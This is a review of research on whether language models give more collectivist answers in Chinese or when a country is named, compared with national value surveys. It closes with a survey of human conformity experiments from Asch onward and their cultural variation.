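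In the experiment on the causes of behaviour, Sun and Wang told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had found that a very similar instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so Sun and Wang's instruction could have removed the effect they were testing for. The published results also give one average gap for each model, without separating ratings of personality from ratings of circumstances. If Sun and Wang averaged the four raw ratings, a shift from blaming the person to blaming the situation would partly cancel out.

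The prompt template may also have made the answers in the two languages more similar. Its instructions were to rely only on the details in the scenario, assume nothing about cultural background, and answer 4, the midpoint, when the scenario gave too little information. Cultural differences appear mostly in what people assume when a story leaves something out, and these instructions discouraged such assumptions. Sun and Wang got the same results with a second template, but it removed only the description of the situation and kept the instructions.

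Sun and Wang report that in the logic experiment, the models correctly answered about 40% of one kind of question and 34% of another. Random guessing would average 50% on yes-or-no questions, so either the models did worse than chance or the figures measure something other than correct answers.

The relationship predictions are stronger evidence because they resemble the task that Lu and colleagues used, and the summary of the experiment mentions no Chinese persona. Two of the eight models shifted, in opposite directions, and the other six did not. This is reasonable evidence that newer models do not generally predict more change when they answer in Chinese. Sun and Wang hardly tested whether these models describe the self as more interdependent in Chinese.

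### Two models crossed with two languages

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (January 2026), Hu, Peng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a model's origin from that of the language of the task. They gave GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 eight tasks in both English and Chinese, using the companies' image generators, DALL-E 3 and iRAG-1.0, for two of them. They collected 100 answers per task from each model in each language, at a temperature of 1.

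Four of the tasks measure thinking style and four measure emotion, but none measures how a person relates to a group. The theory of the two selves links all three, but Kitayama and colleagues found that a person's result on one such task did not predict their result on another. A model could therefore fail all of Hu and colleagues' tasks and still give more interdependent answers in Chinese than in English.

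In the task closest to Lu and colleagues' work, the models rated possible reasons why a member of a team kept arriving late. People in East Asia tend to blame the group or the situation more than North Americans do. In Chinese, the models gave slightly higher ratings to collective causes (3.05 against 2.93 on a 7-point scale) and slightly lower ones to individual causes (4.68 against 4.74). Both differences are in the same direction as in people, but they are tiny. The difference on individual causes came entirely from ERNIE, as GPT-4o did not change reliably. The English story also concerns "Z", who works at a company, while the Chinese one gives the latecomer a familiar Chinese name, Xiao Li, so the differences in ratings may not be due to language alone.

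Other results differed from the human pattern. Japanese people typically mention more of the background than Americans do when describing a scene, but the models mentioned more background objects in English (10.90) than in Chinese (10.06). Hu and colleagues think the models were simply wordier in English. When the models drew landscapes, they included more objects if the request was in Chinese (10.71) than if it was in English (8.91), as the human studies would predict. But they did not place the horizon higher when asked in Chinese, although East Asians usually draw it higher.

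The grouping task asks which two of three items, such as seagull, sky and dog, belong together. East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, because of the relationship between them, and Americans more often pair it with the dog, because both are animals. Hu and colleagues report no overall effect of language on the number of relational pairs, which averaged 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English, but they found that ERNIE chose fewer relational pairs in Chinese (5.30) than in English (6.78), the reverse of the human pattern. Since each model supplied half of the answers, these figures imply that GPT-4o averaged about 8.9 in Chinese and 7.3 in English. Language therefore had a large effect on both models, but the two effects cancelled out in the overall average. GPT-4o changed in the same direction that Lu and colleagues had found with GPT-4.

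In the emotion tasks, the models rated how often a person would ideally like to have various feelings, with 5 as the highest rating. Americans usually want more excitement and less calm than Chinese people do. Consistent with this, the models rated excited feelings higher in English than in Chinese (4.52 against 4.12), but contrary to it, they also rated calm feelings higher in English (4.93 against 4.72). ERNIE, when prompted in English, rated the calm feelings 5.00 in all 100 runs.

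No group of people would answer like that. The calm ratings varied so little that a gap of only 0.21 points between the languages produced a *d* of 0.92. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training taught the models to sound like relentlessly positive assistants, but they did not compare the models before and after that training.

Hu and colleagues used other models to count the objects in pictures and descriptions and the emotional words in free answers, and they did not check a sample of the counts by hand. This unchecked scoring is a weakness, but it does not affect the attribution and feeling ratings.

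### Comparing models by country of origin

Where a model comes from could matter more than the language of the question. For *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 prompts, half about individualism and half about acceptance of hierarchy, and gave each one once to GPT-4, an American model, and ERNIE Bot, a Chinese one. On a scale from −2 (collectivist) to +2 (individualist), GPT-4 scored 1.21 and ERNIE Bot −0.89.

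In one prompt, a software engineer named Meiling has the chance to lead a project that might define her career, but her team is struggling to meet a deadline. GPT-4 advised her to give the team a little help but keep most of her time for the project. ERNIE Bot told her to help the team and postpone the project. In both models, direct dilemmas like this one produced the strongest scores and sentence-completion prompts produced the weakest.

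Fenech-Borg and colleagues also calculated how closely each model matched Geert Hofstede's national scores. On individualism, GPT-4's match was 0.91 for the United States and 0.45 for China, while ERNIE Bot's was 0.48 and 0.85. Readers cannot properly judge these figures because the paper omits the rules for scoring an answer, the formula for the match, the version of ERNIE and the language of the prompts. If the researchers questioned GPT-4 in English and ERNIE Bot in Chinese, they may have measured the effect of language that Lu and colleagues describe. In that study, both models' answers changed with the language, so comparing one model in English with another in Chinese cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the language.

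Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, also found that Western models put autonomy first and Chinese models put harmony first. Hu and colleagues, who did separate a model's origin from language, did not find this pattern. GPT-4o made more of the relational pairings typical of East Asians than ERNIE did (8.10 against 6.04), and ERNIE rated both individual and collective causes higher than GPT-4o did. However, Hu and colleagues measured thinking style, so both results could be right.

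A finer questionnaire gives a more mixed picture. Tang, Zeng and Dong (2025), in *Unveiling Cultural Cognition in AI*, used a 32-item scale that divides individualism and collectivism according to whether people see one another as equals (horizontal) or as ranked (vertical):

| Type | Main idea | Example statement |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal individualism | Being unique and self-reliant | "I am a unique individual" |
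| Vertical individualism | Competing for status | "Competition is the law of nature" |
| Horizontal collectivism | Harmony among equals | "Maintaining harmony within my group is important" |
| Vertical collectivism | Duty and obedience | "Children should be taught to place duty before pleasure" |

Tang and colleagues gave the scale to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ERNIE 3.5 and Qwen2.5. They then asked each model to answer as a person from each of eight countries. They did not vary the prompt language, so the study covers only country personas. They report that most models portrayed Westerners as more horizontally individualist and less vertically collectivist than people from Eastern countries.

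For the United States and China, the published scores support only half of this. The Chinese persona scored higher than the American one on vertical collectivism in nine of the 11 models and equal to it in the other two. But five models, including Claude and Qwen, also made the Chinese persona more horizontally individualist. On horizontal collectivism, the part of the scale that concerns harmony, the Chinese persona scored higher in four models, lower in five and the same in two. A single collectivism score would have hidden this difference between the vertical and horizontal results. The models most consistently gave the Chinese persona more respect for duty and authority.

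### Why the results differ

Lu and colleagues repeated a few questions many times, while Sun and Wang asked a much larger set of questions once each. Suppose a model gives the statement about sticking with one's group an average of 5.0 in English and 5.2 in Chinese. A hundred repetitions can establish that the gap exists for that statement, but not for a different statement about the same idea. Asking 60 different questions tests whether a gap is general, though it can miss one that is confined to certain topics. A real effect of language that is limited to certain topics could therefore produce both sets of results.

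Randomness is a less likely explanation. Sun and Wang list a temperature of zero for both the original study and their own. If they are right, Lu and colleagues' 100 answers to each question were nearly identical, and a statistical test that treats them as independent overstates the certainty of the result.

The original study also used an older model, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 that came well before GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Later training may have made answers more alike across languages. Sun and Wang changed the models, the questions and the instructions together, so we cannot tell from their results which change mattered. Running the original questions on newer models, and the new questions on the old ones, would separate these explanations. All three studies of prompt language used models that are now several generations behind the strongest ones.

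Differences in the instructions probably explain much of the disagreement. A Chinese persona in both languages, a ban on cultural assumptions and a recommended midpoint would each shrink a difference between languages, while Lu and colleagues gave only general instructions. If language works mainly as a hint about whom the answer should fit, its effect should be strongest when the prompt contains no better hint. Evidence from image generators is consistent with this. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (November 2026) compared six text-to-image systems and reports that switching from English to Chinese had a limited effect on the values in the pictures, while changing the named country from the United States to China had a larger one.

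### What a score means when there is no self to report on

A person who rates "I respect decisions made by my group" can remember what happened in a family or a team, but a model has no group and no past behaviour outside its training and the current conversation. Sun and Wang therefore object to using human scales on models at all. They argue that a collectivism scale presupposes a respondent with a self-concept, whereas a model only produces probable continuations of text, so describing its answers as a "social orientation" confuses imitation with a trait. They add that a tendency was never a stable property of the model if one sentence about China can change it.

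Zhang and Lu told Dolan that they do not think AI has a culture in the way people do, and that the answers probably reflect cultural patterns in the training text. Both sides accept that the scores describe the models' output, but they disagree about whether the pattern in that output is general enough to matter.

Tang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings of the 32 statements correlated at 0.97 between two runs, which would be excellent for a person, while the correlation for Vicuna, a small model, was 0.26. But a high correlation shows only that the model answers the same prompt consistently, and GPT-4o's answers changed when the prompt gave it a persona. It scored 65% of the maximum on horizontal collectivism without a persona, 82% as an American and 93% as a Chinese person, so adding the American persona changed the score more than switching from American to Chinese. Researchers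 could treat a person's answers outside the role-play as the true ones, but a model's answers without a persona come from another role, that of the assistant, which its developers trained it to play.

Some questions written for people remain more meaningful than others when models answer them. "Individuals should stick with the group even through difficulties" is about how people should behave, and a model that endorses it may well give advice consistent with it. The circle task was also about the relationships of "an individual" rather than the model's own. Statements about one's own habits or family describe the respondent, and a high score on them may only mean that the model has produced what a typical respondent would write.

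Psychologists usually check that a scale measures what it is meant to measure in two ways, and both are difficult here. The first is to see whether people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with related ones. Vignoles and colleagues arrived at their seven dimensions this way, but the method requires many different respondents, and 100 answers from one model are repeated draws from a single respondent. The second is to see whether scores predict behaviour. The slogan test gives some evidence of this, since GPT's ratings and its advice both became more group-minded in Chinese. The evidence would be stronger if, across a larger set of models, those whose scores changed most with language also changed their advice most.

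Sun and Wang recommend comparing a model's answers with people's answers on the same measure, instead of comparing models with one another. This would also show whether the gap between a model's answers in two languages is as large as the gap in people's answers, but neither their replication nor the study it criticizes has a matching human sample.

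## Models' answers compared with national value surveys

The experiments in Chinese and English had no matching human sample, but national value surveys can supply one. Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked representative samples of adults in many countries about family, work, religion, trust and morals. Geert Hofstede's questionnaire has 24 questions, many of them about work, and researchers combine the answers into six scores per country, including one for individualism. To compare a model with each country, researchers ask it the same questions, average its answers, and measure how far the averages are from the country's.

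### Measuring the distance

The World Values Survey asks respondents to choose, from a list of 11 qualities, up to five that children should learn at home. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) reports how ten models answered this question in 11 languages, with and without a named country. The table gives the percentage of answers that included independence and obedience. The models' figures are averages over all ten models and the prompts for each country.

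| | Independence | Obedience |
|---|---|---|
| People in China | 78 | 6 |
| People in the United States | 55 | 20 |
| Models answering for China | 72 | 11 |
| Models answering for the United States | 94 | 1 |

If independence is one axis of a graph and obedience the other, each row is a point, and the distance between two points is the length of the straight line joining them. For the models' answers for China:

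distance from people in China = √((72 − 78)² + (11 − 6)²) = √61 ≈ 7.8

distance from people in the United States = √((72 − 55)² + (11 − 20)²) = √370 ≈ 19.2

The models' answers for China are closer to Chinese people's answers than to Americans', as they should be. But their answers for the United States are also closer to Chinese people's answers (a distance of 16.8) than to Americans' (43.4). Judged on these two items alone, the models would seem Chinese. Most studies find the opposite, because they use more items, and different ones.

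The models' answers for China were close to Chinese people's own answers, but they also reversed two differences between China and the United States. Chinese people chose independence more often than Americans did and obedience less often, while the models did the reverse. The models' answers match the popular contrast between independent Americans and obedient Chinese better than they match the survey. The survey result does not refute the theory of the two selves, since parents who want an independent child may simply want one who can look after herself, which is only one of the seven dimensions that Vignoles and colleagues found. The reversal does suggest that the models drew more on general descriptions of the two countries than on what parents there say.

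Some researchers add up the absolute differences instead, which gives 6 + 5 = 11 for the first distance. Others calculate a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that shows whether the model's answers rise and fall with people's. A correlation doesn't measure differences in level, so a model that rated everything two points too high could still score 1.

### The early studies of GPT

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues gave World Values Survey questions to OpenAI's GPT and collected 1,000 answers to each. They compared these with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations, using the 262 measures left after they cleaned the data. GPT's answers were most similar to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. They were least similar to those from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

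Atari and colleagues calculated how closely each nation's average answers correlated with GPT's. The similarity was lower for nations more culturally distant from the United States (a correlation of −0.70 across 49 nations) and higher for nations with more income per person (0.85). GPT's answers may therefore reflect rich countries in general more than the United States.

They also gave GPT a version of the Twenty Statements Test, asking it 1,100 times to list ten ways an average person might complete "I am ...". GPT mostly listed personal characteristics, as people in Western samples do, and seldom roles or relationships. The prompt did not mention a country, so GPT's default "average person" was a Westerner.

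*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) tested whether naming a country could change this default. The study used ten survey questions, including ones about trust in other people, respect for authority, and whether children should learn autonomy. Political scientists use the answers to map countries on two dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression and tolerance.

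The study, later extended to models from 2024, covers five versions of GPT and 107 countries and territories. When the prompt named no country, all five versions gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. On the map, GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

Tao and colleagues then told the models, "You are an average human being born in [country] and living in [country]". This reduced the average distance between a model's answers and the real country as follows:

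| Model | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 |

The instruction reduced GPT-4o's average distance by more than a third, but the effect varied widely by country. The distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, while the distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. GPT-4o's default answers happened to resemble those of Finns, but it gave quite different answers when asked to respond as a Finn. A model can therefore be close to a country on the map without having an accurate picture of its people.

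The map is also a coarse measure, because its two dimensions capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions. A model could give the wrong answers on trust and authority and still be placed near the right country. All the prompts were in English, so the study could not measure the effect of prompt language.

### Changing the language or naming the country

*LLMs and Cultural Values* compares the two methods across the widest range of languages. Between November 2024 and April 2025, the researchers tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen. They used 24 items from Hofstede's questionnaire and 39 from the World Values Survey. Native speakers checked and corrected the translations.

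In the language-only condition, the prompt was in the country's main language and told the model to answer from the perspective of "a human". In the other two conditions, it told the model to answer as, for example, a Turkish person, either in Turkish or in English. For each item, the researchers correlated the models' answers for the 11 countries with the national averages. These are the mean correlations:

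| Prompt | Hofstede's six scores | Individualism score alone | 23 World Values Survey items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Local language, country named | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| English, country named | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

Naming the country in English matched the surveys best on every measure. Changing only the language changed the answers about as much as naming a country did, but most of those changes had little to do with how the countries differ. This may explain why the match was worse when the country was named in its local language instead of English.

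The effect of language also depended heavily on the model. On individualism, GPT-4o's answers in the 11 languages correlated with the national scores at 0.79, and Mistral Large's at −0.31. Testing only GPT-4o would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion from testing only Mistral Large.

The researchers also compared each set of answers with every country's answers across all 23 items. The next table shows the correlations for three countries, averaged over the ten models.

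| Country | Prompt | Correlation with its own people | Correlation with Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Chinese only | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| China | Chinese, country named | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| China | English, country named | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| India | Hindi only | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| India | Hindi, country named | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| India | English, country named | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Egypt | Arabic only | 0.26 | 0.69 |
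| Egypt | Arabic, Arab person named | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Egypt | English, Arab person named | 0.48 | 0.47 |

When the prompt was in Hindi, the models answered much more like Americans than like Indians, and telling them to answer as an Indian person barely helped. Only the prompts for Egypt moved the answers far from the American pattern. When the prompt also named the country, using the local language did not lower the average correlation between the models' answers and that country's, which was 0.57 in the local language and 0.55 in English across all 11 countries.

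The models' answers were about as close to those of Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as to those of the United States. Japan is the theory's standard example of an interdependent society, so its place in this group is a reason to be cautious about reading the result as a bias towards independent selves. The 23 items hardly concern the self. Ten are about whether things such as divorce, abortion and casual sex can be justified, and the others are about religion, politics, work, leisure, the economy and science. The researchers had left out the questions on family, friends and children's qualities because the answers varied too little between countries, and Japanese people answer the remaining questions much as Germans do.

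### Two comparisons using Hofstede's scores

In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) compared the two methods for China and the United States. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes the societies that most psychology samples come from. They gave Hofstede's questionnaire to DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 and to OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Each model completed it 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese, both with and without an instruction naming one of the two countries.

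Hofstede's scores run from roughly 0 to 100. When prompted in English with no country named, the six models' scores were on average 18 points from the American scores and 37 from the Chinese ones. Switching the prompt to Chinese reduced the distance from China to 32 points, a fall of 15%. Naming China in an English prompt reduced it to 26, a fall of 30%. Doing both reduced it to 29, so again using the local language brought the scores no closer than naming the country alone. Answers in Chinese with no country named were still closer to the United States (24 points) than to China.

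These averages combine models that behaved very differently. GPT-4.1's answers closely matched China's survey results when it was prompted in Chinese, even with no country named. Answers from both DeepSeek models, which come from a Chinese company, stayed closer to the United States under every prompt. GPT-4's answers were closer to China than to the United States even when it was prompted in English.

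In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), the same two researchers tested eight models with six named countries, without comparing languages. With no country named, five of the eight came closest to the United States. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 came closest to Iran. Naming a country reduced the total distance for every model except Llama 3.1, but the benefit depended on the country:

| Country named | Change in total distance across eight models |
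|---|---|
| India | −22% |
| Japan | −19% |
| China | −17% |
| United States | −13% |
| Iran | +4% |
| France | +14% |

When prompted to answer as French people, all eight models gave answers closer to the American scores than to the French ones. The models may represent Westerners as a single group, without distinguishing the French from Americans.

The distances in both papers depend partly on which models Luther and Brown tested, which makes them less reliable than they look. Each of Hofstede's formulas includes a constant that researchers choose to bring the results into the 0–100 range, and Luther and Brown set it using the full set of models and prompts in each study. In the first paper, DeepSeek-V3 was closer to the United States than V3.1 was, with total distances of 68.5 and 76.3 points. In the second, V3.1 was closer, at 52.1 points to V3's 97.1. *LLMs and Cultural Values* avoided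 the problem by comparing only the order and spacing of countries. Comparisons between languages within one model are more reliable, because the constant is the same for both languages.

### Individualism, family and obedience

Both *LLMs and Cultural Values* and Luther and Brown found that models matched national differences on individualism better than on any of Hofstede's other scores. This is limited evidence that models can reproduce differences in the self, because Hofstede's score measures something narrower. People score high if they rate personal time and interesting work as more important than job security and having a job their family and friends respect.

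Hofstede's country scores are also well known. Textbooks and websites often describe the United States as highly individualist and China as collectivist, so a model can learn the ranking without learning how people in either country answer questions. The question about children is a useful check because its national results are much less well known, and the models did badly on it. The correlation between the models' answers and people's across all 11 countries, calculated from the published percentages, is about 0.35 for independence and 0.39 for obedience.

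People in China and the United States chose unselfishness, another quality on the list, about equally often (29% and 30%), but the models chose it in 23% of their answers for China and 59% of those for the United States. More people chose good manners, perhaps the quality closest to harmony, in China (84%) than in the United States (50%), but the models chose it about a quarter of the time for both.

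The survey question about family cannot distinguish between countries, because nearly everyone everywhere calls family very important, as did the models in 98% of their answers. It also measures how much family matters rather than people's obligations to family, where theories of interdependence predict cultural differences. There is even less evidence on trust. Atari and colleagues analysed the trust questions as a separate group and found a pattern similar to their overall result, while Tao and colleagues used trust only as one of ten variables in the map.

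### Answer order and question format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell argued in 2025 that a model's apparent cultural position may come from the test itself, since that position shifts with the order and format of the answers. For example, a model that is slightly more likely to choose the first option will rate family, religion and work as more important when the scale starts with "very important" than when it ends with it. If this bias is equally strong in every language, it moves the model's answers closer to those of some countries and further from those of others. If it is stronger in Hindi than in English, it also creates a difference between languages that is unrelated to culture.

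*LLMs and Cultural Values* reviews earlier studies, some of which found that models favour the first option or change their answers when irrelevant text comes before the question. Another found that larger models answer fairly consistently across paraphrases and translations, though less so on controversial topics.

The survey comparisons checked for only some possible sources of error. Tao and colleagues replaced "average human being" with nine other descriptions, such as "typical person" and "world citizen", and saw no systematic effect, but they did not vary the order of the answers. Luther and Brown repeated the questionnaire for each prompt, 20 times in one paper and 50 in the other. Repetition measures random variation but cannot reveal a constant preference for the first option.

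In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the researchers varied the temperature and the general instructions, and found that 87% of repeated answers were the same. They did not shuffle the list of children's qualities, and obedience came last, so the models may have chosen it less often because of its position. This position effect could explain why the models chose obedience less often than people did in nine of the 11 countries (all except China and Japan), but it would not easily explain why they chose it more often for China than for the United States.

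A fourth set of prompts, which did not tell the model to answer as a human or as a person from a named country, showed another effect of format. When asked how important leisure was in its life, GPT-4 sometimes answered "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining that an AI needs no leisure. An average of these answers would not represent anyone's view, and the researchers excluded these prompts from their comparisons with people.

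*LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of answer format most directly. It tested four Chinese models in Chinese and four American models in English on nine cultural dimensions from GLOBE, a large international survey of managers and organisations. In one test, the models rated statements from 1 to 7. In the other, they gave short written advice on dilemmas, such as whether to base bonuses on merit, and a panel of four models scored the advice on the same scale.

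| Dimension | Group | Ratings | Written advice | People surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to family and organisation | Chinese | 4.65 | 5.10 | 5.09 |
| Loyalty to family and organisation | American | 3.28 | 4.51 | 5.77 |
| Collective action and sharing | Chinese | 5.08 | 4.84 | 4.56 |
| Collective action and sharing | American | 3.83 | 4.59 | 4.17 |

The Chinese models scored higher on both kinds of collectivism in both formats, but the gap shrank from 1.37 to 0.59 for loyalty and from 1.25 to 0.25 for collective action when the format changed. Among the people surveyed, however, Americans scored higher on loyalty.

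The ratings deserve less trust than the written advice. In the example Karinshak and colleagues print, 1 means "strongly agree", yet they treat low numbers as low scores and describe no step to reverse them. They also found that some models gave higher numbers than others on almost everything, a pattern that disappeared in the written advice. Each group of models answered only in its own language, so the study cannot separate the effect of language from that of the model's origin.

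### An average of cultures or one culture everywhere

On abortion, which people rated from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), the national averages in *LLMs and Cultural Values* ran from 2.06 in Egypt to 7.64 in the Netherlands, with a mean of 3.88. The models' answers ran only from 4.73 for Egypt to 6.59 for the Netherlands, with a mean of 5.59. For every country, the models' answers shifted towards roughly the level of Germany (5.46), well above the middle of the national averages. They would lie near that middle if the models averaged the world's cultures. On most of the ten moral questions, the models' range across countries was between a quarter and a half of the human range.

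The results therefore fit the view that the models give one region's answers in every language better than the view that they average across cultures. Naming a country moved the models' answers part of the way towards those of its people. The region extends beyond the United States, since the models' answers were just as close to Germans' answers as to Americans'. On some questions, the models' answers went further than those of people in any of these countries. Americans rated the justifiability of homosexuality at 6.50, while the models' answers for the United States averaged 9.93. For China, the figures were 2.32 and 8.39.

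Some of the apparent averaging probably comes from caution. On 23 of the 63 items, including government ownership of business and several sensitive moral questions, the models' mean answer was near the midpoint of the scale. Post-training that discourages a model from taking sides would produce the same result without blending cultures. Caution cannot explain the answers to the obedience item, which has no midpoint because respondents either choose obedience or leave it out. More than half of Egyptians chose it, but the models' figure did not exceed 13% for any country.

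## Conformity experiments with people and with models

Conformity experiments record what people do when everyone around them disagrees, while questionnaires and surveys record how people describe themselves. Psychologists have repeated one of these experiments in enough countries to compare the results, and researchers have since adapted it for language models.

### Asch's line-judgement task

In the early 1950s, Solomon Asch invited male American students to what he called a vision test. Each student sat with about eight other people and looked at a card showing one standard line and three comparison lines. Everyone said aloud which comparison line matched the standard, and the student answered last. The others were secretly working for Asch. In the main version, they gave the right answer in six of the 18 rounds and the same wrong answer in the other 12.

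In Asch's line-judging experiments, the wrong line differed from the right one by at least three quarters of an inch, and people who judged the lines alone made almost no mistakes. When the group gave a wrong answer, students repeated it 32% of the time, according to the textbook chapter *Conformity*, by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues. Three quarters of the students did so at least once. When Asch had one member of the group give the right answer, the rate fell to 5%.

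In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for conforming to a group. A student might conclude that the group is more likely to be right than he is, which they called informational influence. Or he might know the group is wrong but go along to avoid standing out, which they called normative influence. Psychologists generally think that Asch's task produces mostly normative influence, because the right answer is so obvious.

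### Bond and Smith's 133 experiments

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined the results of 133 experiments on 4,627 participants in 17 countries. It included only experiments in which one adult judged Asch-type lines while everyone else in the group gave the same answer. In about 30% of the experiments, participants sat in separate booths and saw false reports of the others' answers instead of hearing the others answer aloud.

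For each experiment, Bond and Smith took the number of errors people made under group pressure, subtracted the number made by people judging alone, and divided the result by the standard deviation of the group under pressure. They chose that group's standard deviation because people judging alone hardly ever err. The average effect was large, at 0.92. Across the experiments, participants gave the group's answer in 29% of the rounds in which it was wrong, with a range from 0% to 60%. Close copies of Asch's procedure averaged 25%, below the 37% that Asch reported in 1956 for his full set of experiments.

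The experiments were very unevenly spread:

| Country | Number of experiments |
|---|---|
| United States | 97 |
| Britain | 10 |
| Japan | 5 |
| Belgium | 4 |
| Brazil | 3 |
| France, Fiji | 2 each |
| Canada, Netherlands, Germany, Portugal, Hong Kong, Ghana, Kuwait, Lebanon, Zaire, Zimbabwe | 1 each |

The American average was also 0.92. Some of the largest effects came from other countries: 3.20 among Fijians of Indian descent, 3.11 in a Japanese experiment and 2.72 in Zimbabwe. But one sample of American women produced an effect of 2.56, so a single high result is weak evidence about a country. Even an exact repetition of Asch's first experiment could easily differ from the original by ten percentage points by chance. Ten of the 17 countries have only one experiment each.

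Bond and Smith therefore looked for a pattern across all the countries together. They took each country's individualism score from Hofstede's survey and tested whether it predicted the size of the effect. They controlled for the size of the group, the proportion of women, the year, the difficulty of the lines and several features of the procedure. Each additional point of individualism reduced the predicted effect by 0.007. The United States scores 91 and Japan 46, so the predicted difference between them is:

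(91 − 46) × 0.007 ≈ 0.3 standard deviations

That is a small to medium difference. Two other international surveys of values gave similar results, and in all three analyses a measure of culture predicted conformity better than group size did. In the analysis that used Hofstede's scores, culture and the control variables together explained only about 18% of the variation.

This link is less certain than the statistics suggest. Bond and Smith treated the experiments as separate evidence about culture, but all 97 American ones share a single individualism score, so the comparison between countries depends on the remaining 36. They had no score for Fijians of Indian descent, who produced the largest effect, so they used India's score. They left out Zimbabwe and Zaire, which also lacked scores, though they got very similar results when they filled such gaps with the scores of neighbouring countries.

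The true link may be stronger than the estimate, because Bond and Smith had to assume that their participants shared the values of the people in the surveys. Nearly all the participants were students, who tend to be more individualist than other people in their countries. The evidence supports a tendency towards more conformity in collectivist countries, but it is not strong enough to rank individual countries.

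With the same kinds of controls, conformity in the United States fell steadily after Asch's first studies, by about 0.008 a year. Over 40 years, the decline was about 0.3, as large as the predicted difference between the United States and Japan. Bond and Smith found no sign that conformity fell during the Vietnam War and rose again in the late 1970s, as other researchers had suggested. They thought growing individualism might explain the steady decline, but they had no measurements of how American values had changed.

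In 2023, Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader published a replication of Asch's experiment with 210 participants in Switzerland, each facing five people who worked for the experimenters. Adetula and colleagues report that participants made errors 33% of the time, almost exactly Asch's original rate. When each correct answer earned one Swiss franc, the error rate fell to 25%. On political statements, where no answer is correct, participants followed the group 38% of the time. The replication is evidence that Asch's result was not limited to the 1950s, though one Swiss experiment cannot overturn a trend in American data.

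### Who is in the group

Conformity results from Japan have been inconsistent, although we would expect high conformity there if collectivists conform more. In 1970, Robert Frager found that Japanese students in groups of strangers conformed less than Americans had in a similar experiment, and that some deliberately answered against the group. In 1984, Williams and Sogon found much more conformity in groups of friends than in groups of strangers. The Japanese effect of 3.11 comes from their study.

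This fits Markus and Kitayama's prediction that interdependent people care mainly about the wishes of their in-group. In the American studies, by contrast, Bond and Smith found little difference between groups of friends and groups of strangers. They also cite a questionnaire study in which Japanese students reported conforming less than American students overall but distinguished more sharply between their own groups and other people.

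The Japanese evidence is thin, however. Frager used booths instead of a face-to-face group, which alone may have lowered conformity. In 1985, Matsuda compared three degrees of closeness among Japanese participants and expected the most conformity at the middle level, since close friends can forgive disagreement. The expected differences did not appear.

In Bond and Smith's pooled results, collectivists conformed more than individualists, even though the group in most of the experiments consisted of strangers. This is puzzling if collectivists ignore strangers, because they should then have conformed less. Bond and Smith suggest that participants may have seen unknown students as members of their own group because they were fellow students. In a British experiment that supports this idea, psychology students conformed more to unknown psychology students from a neighbouring university than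 to students of another subject. But researchers did not ask participants in any of the 133 experiments whether they saw the others as part of their own group.

Other results also fit the simple rule poorly. One study found about as much conformity in Brazil, Lebanon and Hong Kong as in Asch's original experiment. Students in Zaire conformed no more than comparable Americans, although Zairian society placed a high value on following group norms. Conformity also differed greatly within countries. In Britain, unemployed people of West Indian background conformed much more than white students.

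John Berry offered an explanation based on how people get their food, as Talhelm later did for rice and wheat regions in China. He argued that farmers and herders should raise obedient children because they depend on stored food and shared routines, while hunters need children who act on their own. In 1967, Berry found more conformity among the Temne, a farming people in Sierra Leone, than among Inuit hunters on Baffin Island. His later studies in Australia, New Guinea and North America supported the theory less strongly. Berry's theory predicts that herders will be obedient, while the theory that Stojcic and colleagues tested with Mongolian students predicts that they will be independent.

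The word "conformity" implies disapproval. A participant who says "line B" while seeing that the answer is line C may regard this as good manners, particularly when the stakes are so low. Bond and Smith point out that we could equally call this behaviour tact and independence tactlessness. They kept the usual term because psychologists know the research by that name.

### A taste for the common pen, or caution

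In an experiment published in 1999, Heejung Kim and Hazel Markus looked for conformity in a choice with no right answer. They asked people at San Francisco airport to fill in a short questionnaire and offered them a pen as thanks. Each person chose from five pens, one or two of which were a different colour from the rest. Most European Americans took a pen of the less common colour, and most East Asians took one of the more common colour. Kim and Markus concluded that people had absorbed their culture's values as personal preferences, with European Americans liking the rarer pen because it was unusual and East Asians liking the other because it was common.

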